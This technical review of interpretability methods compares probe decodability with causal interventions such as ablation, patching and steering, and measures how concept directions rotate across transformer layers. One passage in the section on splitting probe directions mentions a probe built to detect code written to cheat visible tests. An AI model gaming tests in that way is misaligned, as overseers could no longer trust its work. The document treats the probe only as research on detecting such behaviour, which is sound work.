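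Where a state can be read should be compared with where it affects the output by matching onset with onset or peak with peak, but even matched peaks can mislead. Jiang trained the 12-layer transformer Pythia-160M to report nesting depth. Probe accuracy kept rising until it reached 98.8% at layer 12, while removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy most at layer 8, by 30 points on average. From the peaks alone, depth would seem to matter four layers before it is readable, but it was already readable within the first few layers.

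With matched curves, the remaining disagreements fall into four kinds:

- The state is readable before it matters, or after it has stopped mattering.
- Changing the state works, although a probe reads it poorly.
- The state is readable, but the model does not need it.
- The state is readable at one position, but the model stores it across many.

### Readable too early or too late

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts one to ten black shapes in an image with 100% accuracy. This kind of model divides the image into square patches and holds one vector for each, along with a summary token that the final classifier uses to produce the answer. Unlike in a language model, every position can attend to every other.

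The probes predicted the count from the summary token, a random patch containing a shape, or a background patch. For the interventions, Huang and Chang took pairs of images that differed in the number of shapes and swapped one vector at a time. The table shows the results for the summary token and the patch of a shape that appears in both images.

| Layers | Summary token: probe | Summary token: swap changes the answer | Shape's patch: probe | Shape's patch: swap changes the answer |
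|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | low | no | low | no |
| Middle | above 90% | no | rising, still imprecise | yes |
| Last | above 90% | yes | above 90% | no |

The summary token holds a good estimate of the count several layers before swapping its state has any effect on the answer. This is probably because later layers keep writing to the token. After a swap in a middle layer, the shapes' patches still hold information from the original image, so attention can restore the original count. Huang and Chang suggest this explanation but call it preliminary. Blocking the summary token's attention to the patches after the swap would test it. If the answer then changed, later writing would explain why the swap alone had no effect.

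The shapes' patches show the opposite timing. In the last layers, a probe can read the count from them with over 90% accuracy, but swapping them has no effect. Part of this follows from the architecture, because the classifier uses only the summary token. The experiment adds the finding that the count is easy to read from these patches. It was also easy to read from background patches, which suggests that attention spreads the count across the whole image whether or not later steps use it.

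In language models too, a state can be easiest to read at a late layer but affect the output more at an earlier one. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) tested how models represent the size of numbers when comparing them. At layer 5, patching along the magnitude direction changed the answer's probability by 0.028, about four times the effect of a control. At layer 23, where distances between the numbers' vectors matched their magnitudes best, the change was 0.011, only 1.22 times the control. A researcher who chose layer 23 for its clear geometry would therefore have intervened where magnitude hardly affected the answer. Both effects are small, however, so the evidence for an effect at layer 5 is modest.

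### Effective although poorly readable

In the middle layers of the counting model, the shapes' patches affect the answer even though probes read the count poorly from them. If image 1 contains only shape A and image 2 contains A and B, copying A's patch from image 2 into image 1 changes the answer from one to two. The swap adds no visible object, so A's patch must carry something about the rest of the image.

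Much of the mismatch may arise because the probe had to choose among ten counts, while the swap only had to change the model's answer from one count to the next. If a patch recorded only whether the image contains another shape, for example, a probe would classify every one-shape image correctly and guess among nine counts for the rest, for an accuracy of 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/9 = 20%. Yet swapping that patch could completely reverse the model's choice between one and two.

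Some results fit this explanation. When Huang and Chang moved a rectangle's patch from a three-shape image into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose to two at layers 8 and 9 but never to three. In another test, though, swapping the patches of two squares raised the answer from two to three, so the patches must carry more than the information that other shapes are present.

The mismatch may also depend on how the information is encoded. The probe had to use the same weights for every location and both kinds of shape, whereas the swap put a vector back where it came from. If a state's direction depends on location, the probe would miss it but the swap would be unaffected. Training a probe on the two counts in the swapped pairs, at the swapped position, would show how much of the mismatch is real. Huang and Chang ran swaps on only 20 image pairs in one model, so training such a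 probe would require generating more images.

### Readable but not needed

The bracket study from the introduction, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, looks like the clearest case of a readable state that the model does not need. Its transformers have two layers with one attention head each and predict the next bracket in sequences such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

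In four models, attention in the second layer put over 98% of its weight on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. A linear probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance in nesting depth in the same models, but removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not lower accuracy.

It makes sense that the final prediction does not need depth, since knowing that three brackets are open is not enough to choose between a round and a square closing bracket. Depth could still help attention find the matching bracket, but the removal could not test this because the researchers removed depth only from the last layer's output, after attention had finished. The zero effect therefore shows only that the unembedding does not need depth.

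The appendix tests attention directly. Attention weights come from dot products between a query vector at the reading position and key vectors at the positions it might read. Removing the probe's directions from both kinds of vector lowered the attention on the matching bracket by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32. This suggests the model uses these directions to find the bracket. If so, depth is still readable after it has stopped affecting the output.

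The account of this test gives no result for removing random directions from queries and keys, though, so some of the damage to attention could come from removing an eighth or more of each vector. The models are only 64 dimensions wide, and removing 8 random dimensions from their residual stream lowered accuracy by 0.485, compared with 0.015 for 8 dimensions chosen by a probe for the distance between brackets.

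### Taking a probe direction apart

A direction can also mix parts that matter with parts that do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to judge factual statements falsely. They divided the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active directions out of a large set, here 16,384. If feature i has direction d_i and activation f_i, the probe's output is approximately

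w·h ≈ Σ f_i·(w·d_i)

They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, |w·d_i|, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in f_i. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer changed.

| What they removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
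|---|---|---|
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's output more than three times as far as removing the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. A smaller disturbance can't explain the smaller effect on answers, because removing the probe-aligned features took away more of the residual stream (13.9% of its length, against 5.7%).

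But the third row limits what we can conclude from the paper's title. A feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active, so it is a mistake to judge what the probe reads by alignment alone. When features were selected by both alignment and activation, the set that moved the probe most also changed the most answers. Removing the entire probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour in this model at this layer.

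The method also depends on whether the autoencoder captures what the probe reads. For a second probe, which detects code written to cheat visible tests, the autoencoder's rebuilt activations kept only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing features changed the probe's predictions on the rebuilt activations but barely changed them on the real ones. When the autoencoder loses this much of the signal, we can conclude little from a null result after removing features.

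### Readable at one position but stored across many

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five solved examples of a task followed by a new input. The eight tasks included putting a word in capitals, repeating it and naming its opposite. From layer 4 onwards, a simple classifier identified the task with 100% accuracy from the model's internal state at the last token of the examples.

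To change the task, they averaged the vectors at that token over ten prompts for a different task and put the average into the original prompt. The model did not switch tasks at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the first token of the new input also failed at every layer. Setting the last example token to zero at layer 14 left accuracy at 100%, so the model did not need that position.

Replacing all the example tokens at once at layer 8 did work for some tasks. When the original task was to repeat a word and the donor task was to capitalise it, the model capitalised in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the answers in the examples gave 94%, and replacing only the inputs gave 0%. The fairest comparison with the single-position result uses the same task pairs throughout. For three pairs that transferred well, the success rate depended on how many answer tokens Cheng and Zhang replaced:

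| Answer tokens replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the donor task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

Cheng and Zhang find that the model works perfectly without the last answer token, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that each answer token contributes necessary information. A simpler explanation is that every example indicates the task, and the unchanged examples outweigh the replaced ones. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism of this kind in Gemma-2 2B. The lower layers build a representation of each example, using information from the examples before it, and higher layers combine these representations. A classifier can identify the task from any one of them, but if one is changed, the model can still combine the others.

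The 96% is also far above the average across all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, which was 16.7%. Only seven pairs reached 50%. One of the successes may be an artefact of scoring. Transfer from capitalising to doubling a number was 100%, but capitalising a number leaves it unchanged, so a model that merely copied its input would have counted as capitalising. Transfer in the reverse direction was 0%, as expected, because a word can't be doubled like a number.

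The experiments also leave open whether a single position stores the task. Cheng and Zhang tested the last example token, a separator and the first token of the new input. They did not test the final token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer and where the combined task information should end up. Their result shows that the task is not stored in any one of the tested positions, which is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

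### When steering fails and patching works

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is supposed to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested seven models on 48 sentences of these two types in English, Chinese and German. The "promised" type is harder because the nearest noun is the wrong answer. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered 25% of these questions correctly, while a probe identified the right person with 90.3% accuracy.

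They then tried to correct the model by steering along the probe's direction and along the difference of class means. Neither changed any answers, even at strengths where steering began to push every answer towards the same option. In a second experiment, they replaced the vectors at the two names and the verb with those from another sentence of the same type, the donor. They scored this by how often it corrected a wrong answer when the model had answered the donor correctly, minus how often it did so when the model had answered the donor wrongly.

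| Model | Best probe layer | Best patching layer | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 9 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 18 | 18 to 20 | +0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 16 | 26 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 17 | 27 | +0.19 |

Lu and colleagues infer that the probe's direction is not the one the model uses for its output, and that instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) moves the usable form about ten layers later. The first inference is plausible, but the steering was done at the probe's layer, while the successful patch was ten layers later. Steering could therefore have failed because of the layer, the direction or both. Steering at layer 26 with a direction from that layer would help to separate these explanations.

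The evidence for the ten-layer shift is also limited because the patching experiments started at each model's best probe layer and moved only towards the output, so they could not have found an earlier peak. For the two base models, the best patching layer is at or near the edge of the range tested. The probe in the small models also relied partly on recognising the verb, since it failed on verbs absent from its training data. Only the 14B model passed that test. Its ten-layer gap is therefore better evidence than the 0.6B model's, though the patching effect in the 14B model is half as large.

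The five studies differ so much in design that their numbers cannot be ranked against each other.

| Study | Design | Main numbers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chang | Vision transformer that counts shapes; probes and whole-vector swaps | Summary token over 90% readable in middle layers; swaps work only in the last ones | One model, 20 image pairs; ten-way probe against swaps between two counts |
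| *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use* | Two-layer bracket models; removal of directions and attention links | Loss of 0.967 without the link to the matching bracket, 0 without depth | Depth removed only after the last layer |
| Cheng and Zhang | Eight tasks with five examples each; one or many positions replaced | 100% probe accuracy, 0% transfer from one position, 96% for the best-studied pair with all | Average of 16.7% over all pairs; final token untested |
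| Tiwari and colleagues | Truth probe split into autoencoder features | 6.1% of answers changed by the most aligned features, 18.1% by the whole direction | One model and one layer for the main result |
| Lu and colleagues | 48 sentences; steering and patching | No answers changed by steering; patching score up to +0.37 | Steering and best patch at different layers; no patches before the probe's best layer |

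### What a null result can mean

When an intervention has no effect, this is evidence that the model does not use a state only if the intervention changed that state everywhere later layers could read it. In most of the studies above, the intervention did not do this. The most common reasons are that a copy of the state remained, the intervention changed the wrong direction, or the change was too small. Each reason needs a different check.

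Removing the copy of a state that a probe reads can leave another copy that the model can still use. In a minimal example from Jiang, a layer writes a binary value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate, and so can the model. Training a new probe after the removal checks for such a copy. In Jiang's experiments, new probes almost always recovered the original accuracy, so the size of the performance loss did not show whether the model needed the state.

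A stronger test removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe, removes that direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. One of Jiang's tasks was to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Removing a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%. In a four-layer transformer, removing about 96 of the 128 directions by repeated probing eliminated 94.5% of the accuracy above chance, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated 0.1%. Even then, a new probe was right 65.6% of the time, so the removal was incomplete.

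Other components can also hold copies. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that testing one component at a time cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. Both can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when removed, as long as the primary component is in place. Once it is gone, removing the backup does damage, while removing the irrelevant component still does not. *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds that one concept may be split across several autoencoder features and several tokens, and for that reason it prefers steering to removal.

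Later layers may also rebuild the original state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* found that replacing an activation at one layer had almost no effect, while replacing it at all later layers as well produced the donor's answer on every prompt. Comparing the two results can show whether later layers undo a patch. At the final position, however, patching all later layers is bound to succeed, so its success doesn't show when the state began to affect the output.

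If an intervention clearly changes the output but not in the predicted way, the step was large enough and the problem is more likely the direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction that should make answers more accurate, in models that run the same layers repeatedly. Stronger interventions changed the outputs more, but none of the seven changed behaviour as intended. The natural next test is to patch the whole vector at the same layer and position, and then to patch several directions at once. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends patching several directions after a null result at the layer where the probe works best. In one of its models even this had no selective effect, which the paper takes as a sign that the information was entangled with the model's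 general abilities.

**Too small a step.** Increasing the strength is an easy way to check for this, but a large step can create an effect that has little to do with the state. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steps of the size that occur naturally did almost nothing. In Llama, much larger steps had an effect of 0.824, while other directions of the same length did little or worked against the target. In Qwen, a vector for a different task scored higher (0.665) than the vector for the intended task (0.544), so the effect was not specific to the state.

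The control intervention also needs to move the activation by a comparable amount. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) sets the activation's value along a direction to the average of the opposite class. The two classes have nearly the same average along a random direction, so this procedure barely moves the activation there. The paper therefore adds a second control, a direction for response style along which the classes do differ. Recording how far each intervention moves the activation would make such comparisons easier to judge.

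Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, put several of these explanations into one formula. Let p be the model's distribution over the next token, r a list with 1 for every word that expresses a concept and 0 for the rest, v the steering vector, and J the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the steered activation. For a small step, the change in the total probability of the concept's words is approximately

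σ(J·v) × σ(r) × corr(r, J·v)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its probability under p. The first factor, capacity, measures how much v changes the output at all. The last, alignment, measures whether the change favours the concept's words. A negative correlation makes steering suppress the concept it should promote.

Low responsiveness, the middle factor, can also cause a null result, whatever the direction. If the concept's words have total probability P, responsiveness is σ(r) = √(P(1 − P)). This is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and 0.01 when P is 0.0001, so the same vector has a fiftieth of the effect in the second case. Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. A study reporting a null result should therefore include a prompt on which the concept's words are plausible next words. The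 formula holds only for small steps, and this version covers only the next token.

Shafran and Geva also found that the output is typically sensitive to only 23 to 47 directions at a time, depending on the model, and that these directions vary with the context. When they restricted linear probes to the most sensitive directions for each concept, median steering scores improved by 17% to 118% across models, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently put some weight on directions that help detect a concept but hardly affect the output.

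*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness C, how fully it changes the target state, and selectivity S, how little it changes other states. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), so an intervention that does nothing has a reliability of 0 even though it is perfectly selective. An intervention with low completeness can miss a real effect of the target state on the output, and one with low selectivity can produce an effect by changing other states.

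Null results that pass these checks are rare. In one of four training runs of a small Mamba on the odd-or-even task, Jiang removed 23 directions. A new probe was then right 51.4% of the time, about chance, but the model still solved the task. At that layer, the model did not depend on any form of the state that a linear probe could read, although it may have kept a nonlinear copy.

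## Measuring whether a state's direction turns between layers

An intervention along a probe's direction can fail because the model represents the state along a different direction at that layer. The risk is greatest when a researcher estimates a direction at the layer where this is easiest and then uses it at another layer. Three measurements help to judge whether a direction can be reused this way. Cosine similarity compares the directions from two layers, a transfer matrix shows how well one layer's probe works on another layer's activations, and a Procrustes fit estimates the single rotation that best maps the whole residual stream at one layer onto the stream at another.

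These comparisons require the layers to share a coordinate system, which they do because they all share one residual stream. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, explains that rotating the residual stream leaves a model's output unchanged only if the embeddings, all the layers and the unembedding share the rotation. A shared rotation preserves the angles between directions at different layers, so the angle between a state's directions at layers 10 and 20 is a property of the model.

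An angle between directions in two separately trained models has no such meaning. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared copies of small transformers trained from different random seeds. The rotation that best aligned their residual streams was indistinguishable from a random one.

### The cosine between two layers

Let u(i) and u(j) be vectors of length one that point from one value of a state to the other at layers i and j, for example normalised differences of class means. Their cosine is

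c(i, j) = u(i)·u(j)

The cosine similarity between a state's directions at two layers is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The comparison requires the same type of probe at both layers, because different types can find nearly perpendicular directions even at a single layer.

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is 0.036 in a stream with 768 dimensions and 0.016 in one with 4,096. A cosine of 0.1 in the larger stream is far above chance, even though the two directions are 84° apart. The average absolute cosine is about √(2/(πd)), or 0.029 and 0.012 respectively. Real activations vary mostly along a small share of the dimensions, so unrelated directions estimated from real data can have larger cosines. The cosine between an unrelated variable's directions at the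 same two layers is a more realistic baseline.

Estimation error also keeps the cosine below 1 when the direction does not turn at all. To find out by how much, a researcher splits the data into halves A and B, estimates the direction at one layer on each half, and computes

r(l) = u_A(l)·u_B(l)

This value is usually called the noise floor, although it is the highest cosine to expect, not the lowest. It can differ between layers. If u(i) comes from half A and u(j) from half B, and the direction does not turn, the expected cosine is about

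√(r(i)·r(j))

With r = 0.97 at one layer and 0.50 at the other, an unchanged direction would give a cosine of only 0.70. The two layers use different halves of the examples because the residual stream carries much of its content forward. Using the same examples at both layers would give the two estimates some of the same error, making the directions look more alike than they are.

The cosine should keep its sign. A full reversal has a cosine of −1 but an absolute cosine of 1, the same as no change. A probe from the first layer would then be wrong on every example at the second, and steering along the old direction would push the state the wrong way. (Two instructions can also give a state opposite directions at the same layer, which comparing layers under one instruction would miss.)

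### Concept directions in 29 models

The largest set of such cosines is in the second version of *Geometric Evolution Maps*, which Henry published in August 2026. It covers 17 concepts, such as negation, sarcasm and certainty, in 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters (493 concept and model pairs). For nearly every concept, Henry used 250 pairs of sentences in which only one sentence expresses the concept. The direction at each layer is the normalised difference between the class means at the last token.

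Henry divided each model's depth into regions around the peaks of the separation score S(l) and compared the direction at the first layer of each region with the direction at its last. The absolute cosine between the two directions averaged 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73°. The absolute cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the pairs and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Model averages ranged from 0.10 for GPT-2 to 0.49 for Qwen2.5-3B.

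For comparison, Henry split the set of sentence pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models from six families, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970, so estimation error seems to explain little of the drop to 0.285.

But the 0.970 comes from the layer where the classes are furthest apart and the direction is easiest to estimate, while the 0.285 involves a direction from the first layer of a region, where the concept may hardly be present. Henry did not measure the floor at the entry layers, but acknowledges this mismatch and thinks it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

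By the formula above, if the errors at the two layers were independent, noise alone would produce a cosine of 0.285 when two estimates at the entry layer agreed with a cosine of only 0.08. Such weak agreement seems unlikely for regions that start midway through a model. It is more plausible for the first region of each pair, because Henry's regions cover the full depth and the first one always starts at the model's first layer. Reporting these first regions (493 of the 1,091) separately, with their own noise floor, would show how much of the average turn is real.

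The average also depends on where the regions begin and end. Regions with more layers had lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53), so dividing the same models more finely would raise the average. The largest turn between two adjacent layers hardly depends on a region's length. It averaged about 52° (0.380 on Henry's scale of one minus the absolute cosine).

Henry takes the absolute value of every cosine because the sign of a difference of means depends on which class counts as positive. But that choice is the same at both layers, so the sign of the cosine between the two layers' directions is informative. Without the sign, the published figures would be the same whether a concept's direction stayed the same or reversed.

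The same split of the data shows whether a study has enough examples. Gemma-2-2B had a noise floor of only 0.760, although probes could classify the sentences well. The differences between its paired sentences are spread over many more dimensions than in other models, which makes their average harder to estimate. Henry models the agreement between two estimates from n sentence pairs each as

r(n) = 1 / (1 + k/n)

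with a median k of about 49 for Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for GPT-2. Reaching an agreement of 0.95 takes 19k pairs, or roughly 930 for Gemma and 63 for GPT-2. These are extrapolations, and another fit for Gemma gave a k of 81.

### Does it help to wait until the direction settles?

If directions turn while a concept is forming, a direction from after the turn might be more useful. Henry tested this by removing the concept's direction from the stream and measuring how much class separation remained at the final layer. One version removed the direction at the separation peak of each region. The other took the direction from the end of each region and removed it at the next layer. The second version left less separation in 341 of 493 pairs (69.2%).

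Removing a direction at a later layer has an advantage unrelated to turning, because the model has fewer layers left to rebuild the concept. Henry therefore added a control that removed a direction at a layer of similar depth, chosen without regard to whether the direction had settled. Removal at the layer after the region worked better than this control in only 263 of 493 pairs (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance, so depth is enough to explain the gain.

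An earlier version of this control gave the opposite result, favouring the layer after the region in 94.5% of the testable pairs. However, it compared removals at an average of 2.57 layers with a removal at a single, usually much shallower layer. Matching the number and depth of the layers eliminated the advantage.

The corrected control uses the available layer closest in depth, which is often a near neighbour where the direction may also have settled. The result therefore shows that the exact end of a region isn't special, but it can't fully separate the effect of settling from the effect of depth.

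In a more direct test, Henry compared how well the directions classify held-out sentences across six models and all 17 concepts. With the difference of means, the area under the ROC curve changed by −0.0055 (95% interval −0.0165 to 0.0005) when Henry moved from the separation peak to the layer after the region. This area is 1 when every positive example ranks above every negative one, and 0.5 at chance. Henry's results give no reason to search for the layer where a direction stops turning if the aim is just to read the state.

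### What a low cosine leaves open

Suppose the stream holds b·u at an early layer, as in the constructed five-layer model, and a later layer adds 3b·v, with v perpendicular to u. The new difference of means points along u + 3v. Its cosine with u is only 0.32, although b·u is still there and a probe that reads along u still works. A cosine of 0.285 would need an added component about 3.4 times as long as the original. Since the stream's length grows rapidly with depth, that ratio is not unusual.

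A low cosine can therefore mean that the state is no longer encoded along its old direction, or that a later layer added a stronger copy along another direction while the original remained. Testing the old probe at the later layer distinguishes these cases. The table shows this for a stream that holds b·u at the early layer and has no other content along u or v.

| Later layer holds | Cosine with u | Old probe | Newly trained probe |
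|---|---|---|---|
| b·u | 1 | works | works |
| b·u + 3b·v | 0.32 | works | works |
| b·v | 0 | at chance | works |
| −b·u | −1 | always wrong | works |
| nothing about b | no direction to compare | at chance | at chance |

Only the third row shows a 90° rotation. In the last row, an estimator still returns a direction, because the difference between two sample means is never exactly zero. A cosine computed from that direction reflects noise, so a cosine is meaningful only if the newly trained probe beats its controls.

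### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix applies this test to every pair of layers. Entry T(i, j) is the score of a probe that was trained at layer i and then tested, without retraining, at layer j:

T(i, j) = share of test inputs for which sign(w(i)·h(j) + b(i)) is correct

Here w(i) and b(i) are the weights and threshold of the probe from layer i, and h(j) is the residual stream at layer j. These are the same probes trained at every layer to find the decodability onset. The researcher tests each probe at every layer on held-out inputs, then compares each entry with the diagonal entry T(j, j), the score of the probe trained at the layer being tested.

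Without this comparison, a drop in accuracy could mean only that the state is hard to read at layer j. The diagonal entry T(i, i) also matters, because if a probe can't read the state at layer i, where it was trained, its failure at layer j isn't evidence that the direction turned.

The matrix need not be symmetric. An early probe tested at a late layer shows whether the state can still be read along the early direction. A late probe tested at an early layer shows whether the state could already be read along the late direction.

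Transfer is more forgiving than the cosine. Suppose the two classes have the same spread σ in every direction, their means at layer j are a distance D apart, and the probe's threshold lies midway between them. A probe from layer i then has an accuracy of

Φ(D·c(i, j) / (2σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c(i, j) is the cosine between the probe and the difference of means at layer j. With D = 6σ, accuracy is 99.9% for a cosine of 1, still 93% for a cosine of 0.5 and 80% for a cosine of 0.285. A direction can thus turn by 60° and remain useful for reading a state with well-separated classes.

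Accuracy can also fall when the direction has not turned. The stream's length and average change between layers, so the old threshold may put nearly all inputs in one class. The area under the ROC curve avoids this because it depends only on how the probe ranks the inputs. A value near 1 means that the old direction still separates the classes, and a value near 0 means that it has reversed.

### Transfer in a Sudoku model

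Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer to write out the steps of solving Sudoku puzzles. It filled in 97.5% of unseen grids without an error. They then trained 243 linear probes per layer at the token that ends the list of given digits. Each probe predicted whether one of the nine digits already appeared in one of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, such as a 7 in the top row.

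In the transfer matrix, probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, but probes trained on layers 4 to 7 were nearly perfect at every layer in that range.

The failure of the early probes is not evidence of a turn, because probes trained and tested at the same layer also became nearly perfect only at layer 4. Before that, there was no reliable direction to transfer. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the state is absent in the early layers, appears at layer 4 and then remains stable. Their evidence for stability is strong for this model, but "absent" may be an overstatement. They scored the probes by exact match, which requires a whole group of answers to be right at once, and this can make a state that becomes readable gradually seem to appear suddenly. For example, if nine independent answers were each right 90% of the time, all nine would be right only 39% of the time.

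The researchers also changed the residual stream along the probes' directions so that a digit seemed to be already present in the row, column and box of the cell the model was about to fill. This changed the model's top prediction in at least 95% of cases at every layer they tested, including the earliest. Without a control that makes equally large changes in random directions, it is unclear whether the early layers already represented the state or the change disrupted the model.

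The same study shows that a fixed threshold can make a probe seem to fail when its direction still works. When Kniazev and Fijalkow tested the probes later in the solution, exact-match accuracy fell steadily towards zero, even though the area under the ROC curve for layers 4 to 7 stayed at about 1.0. The directions still separated present digits from absent ones, but as the grid filled up, nearly every digit was present in nearly every row, and the old thresholds no longer fit. The transfer matrix between layers also uses exact match, so shifted thresholds could explain some of its failures.

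### A state that is readable on both sides of the turn

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) provides a better test because its probes also worked in early layers. They predicted how strongly Gemma-3-27B prefers a task, as measured by its choices between pairs of tasks. The correlation between their predictions and these preferences rose from about 0.6 at layer 2 to 0.83 at layer 32.

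The study reports the cosines between probes from different layers and how well those same probes work at other layers. Probe directions from layers 2 to 17 were almost perpendicular to those from layers 29 to 59. Within the later group, all cosines were at least 0.5, and those between neighbouring layers were at least 0.8. Probes also transferred poorly between the early and late groups, but from about layer 26 onwards, a probe from one layer predicted preferences at another nearly as well as that layer's own probe.

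This rules out the simplest explanation for the Sudoku result, that the early probes had nothing to transfer. Early and late probes may still read different things. For example, preferences correlate with topic, and an early probe may mostly detect words that indicate the topic.

An experiment at layer 32 shows that a probe can rely on a signal that only correlates with preference. After the researchers removed the main preference direction, a new probe still predicted preferences well on topics from its training data, but its predictions for other topics collapsed. Several directions therefore correlate with preference, but only the main one generalises. Testing the layer 2 probes on new topics would show whether they read preference itself. Without that test, the direction may have turned between layers, or the probe may have switched to a better signal.

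### The Procrustes fit

Cosines and transfer matrices follow one state at a time. The orthogonal Procrustes fit asks whether the whole stream turns together. Let X and Y be matrices that hold the residual stream at two layers, with one row per token and each layer's average subtracted. The fit finds the rotation R that minimises

‖X·R − Y‖²

where the norm is the sum of all squared entries. (R may also include a reflection.) The solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

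XᵀY = U·S·Vᵀ, R = U·Vᵀ

One way to score the fit is

R² = 1 − ‖X·R − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

A score of 1 means the rotation reproduces the later layer's states exactly. A rotation cannot change a vector's length, so growth in the stream's length also lowers the score unless the fit includes a scale factor.

The fit needs far more tokens than the stream has dimensions. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, so with few data points it can match unrelated states. In the extreme case of a single direction, a rotation can always map it exactly onto any other. Researchers should therefore fit R on one set of data and score it on another.

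The score also needs a baseline with no rotation, where the identity matrix I replaces R. Each layer only adds to the stream, so adjacent layers are similar anyway.

The size of a rotation can mislead in the same way as an angle. If R turns everything by the same angle θ, its distance from the identity is

‖R − I‖ = √(2d(1 − cos θ))

For a random rotation, the distance is about √(2d), which is 11.3 for d = 64 and 32 for d = 512. Values near this level may reflect noise, because the data barely constrain the fit in dimensions where the residual stream hardly varies.

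In *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026) fitted a rotation to the change between each pair of adjacent layers in six models. The size of the rotation was nearly constant with depth, while the part of the change that no rotation could explain was largest between the last two layers. According to Oskin, whose study is described below, they caution that their rotation sizes may be at the level expected by chance. The result for the unexplained part doesn't depend on those sizes.

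### Concepts turn together, but the answer is mostly new

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) used a Procrustes fit to test whether concept directions turn together. Oskin trained nine copies of a 12-layer transformer with 125 million parameters and a 768-dimensional stream. The measurements come from the five copies that trained successfully.

Oskin fitted the rotation between adjacent layers on about 250,000 ordinary token vectors, without using the concept directions. The rotation predicted the positions of the concept directions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they did not move. It therefore explains about 70% of what the no-movement assumption leaves unexplained. A rotation fitted on one set of inputs kept 98% to 99% of this accuracy on another, so it hardly depends on the text.

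The average turn was about 29° per layer. The formula above converts this to a distance of 13.9 from the identity, well below the 39 expected for a random rotation in 768 dimensions.

A state's direction can turn even if turning serves no function. Oskin approximates what a layer adds to the stream as A·h, where h is the state and A is a matrix. If A were symmetric, adding A·h could stretch the stream but would not turn it in this sense. Nothing in a transformer makes A symmetric, and in these models it was almost as asymmetric as a random matrix. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) studied a related matrix in three larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Its early layers were dominated by rotation and its late layers were closer to symmetric, so turning may matter less near the output.

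Oskin next tested whether the model produces its answer by rotating earlier content towards the output directions. Over the last four layers, the best single rotation explained only 0.38 of the change in the residual stream. About 64% of the final state was content that could not have come from rotating the earlier state, and the stream vector became 1.74 times as long. The results were similar at the entry into the middle layers, where a rotation explained 0.33 of the change and 81% of the content was new.

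The 0.93 and the 0.38 are not directly comparable, because the first is for concept directions over one layer and the second is for whole token vectors over several. Four steps at 0.93 would still give about 0.75, so the longer span alone probably does not explain the difference. Running both measurements over the same layers would show whether it does.

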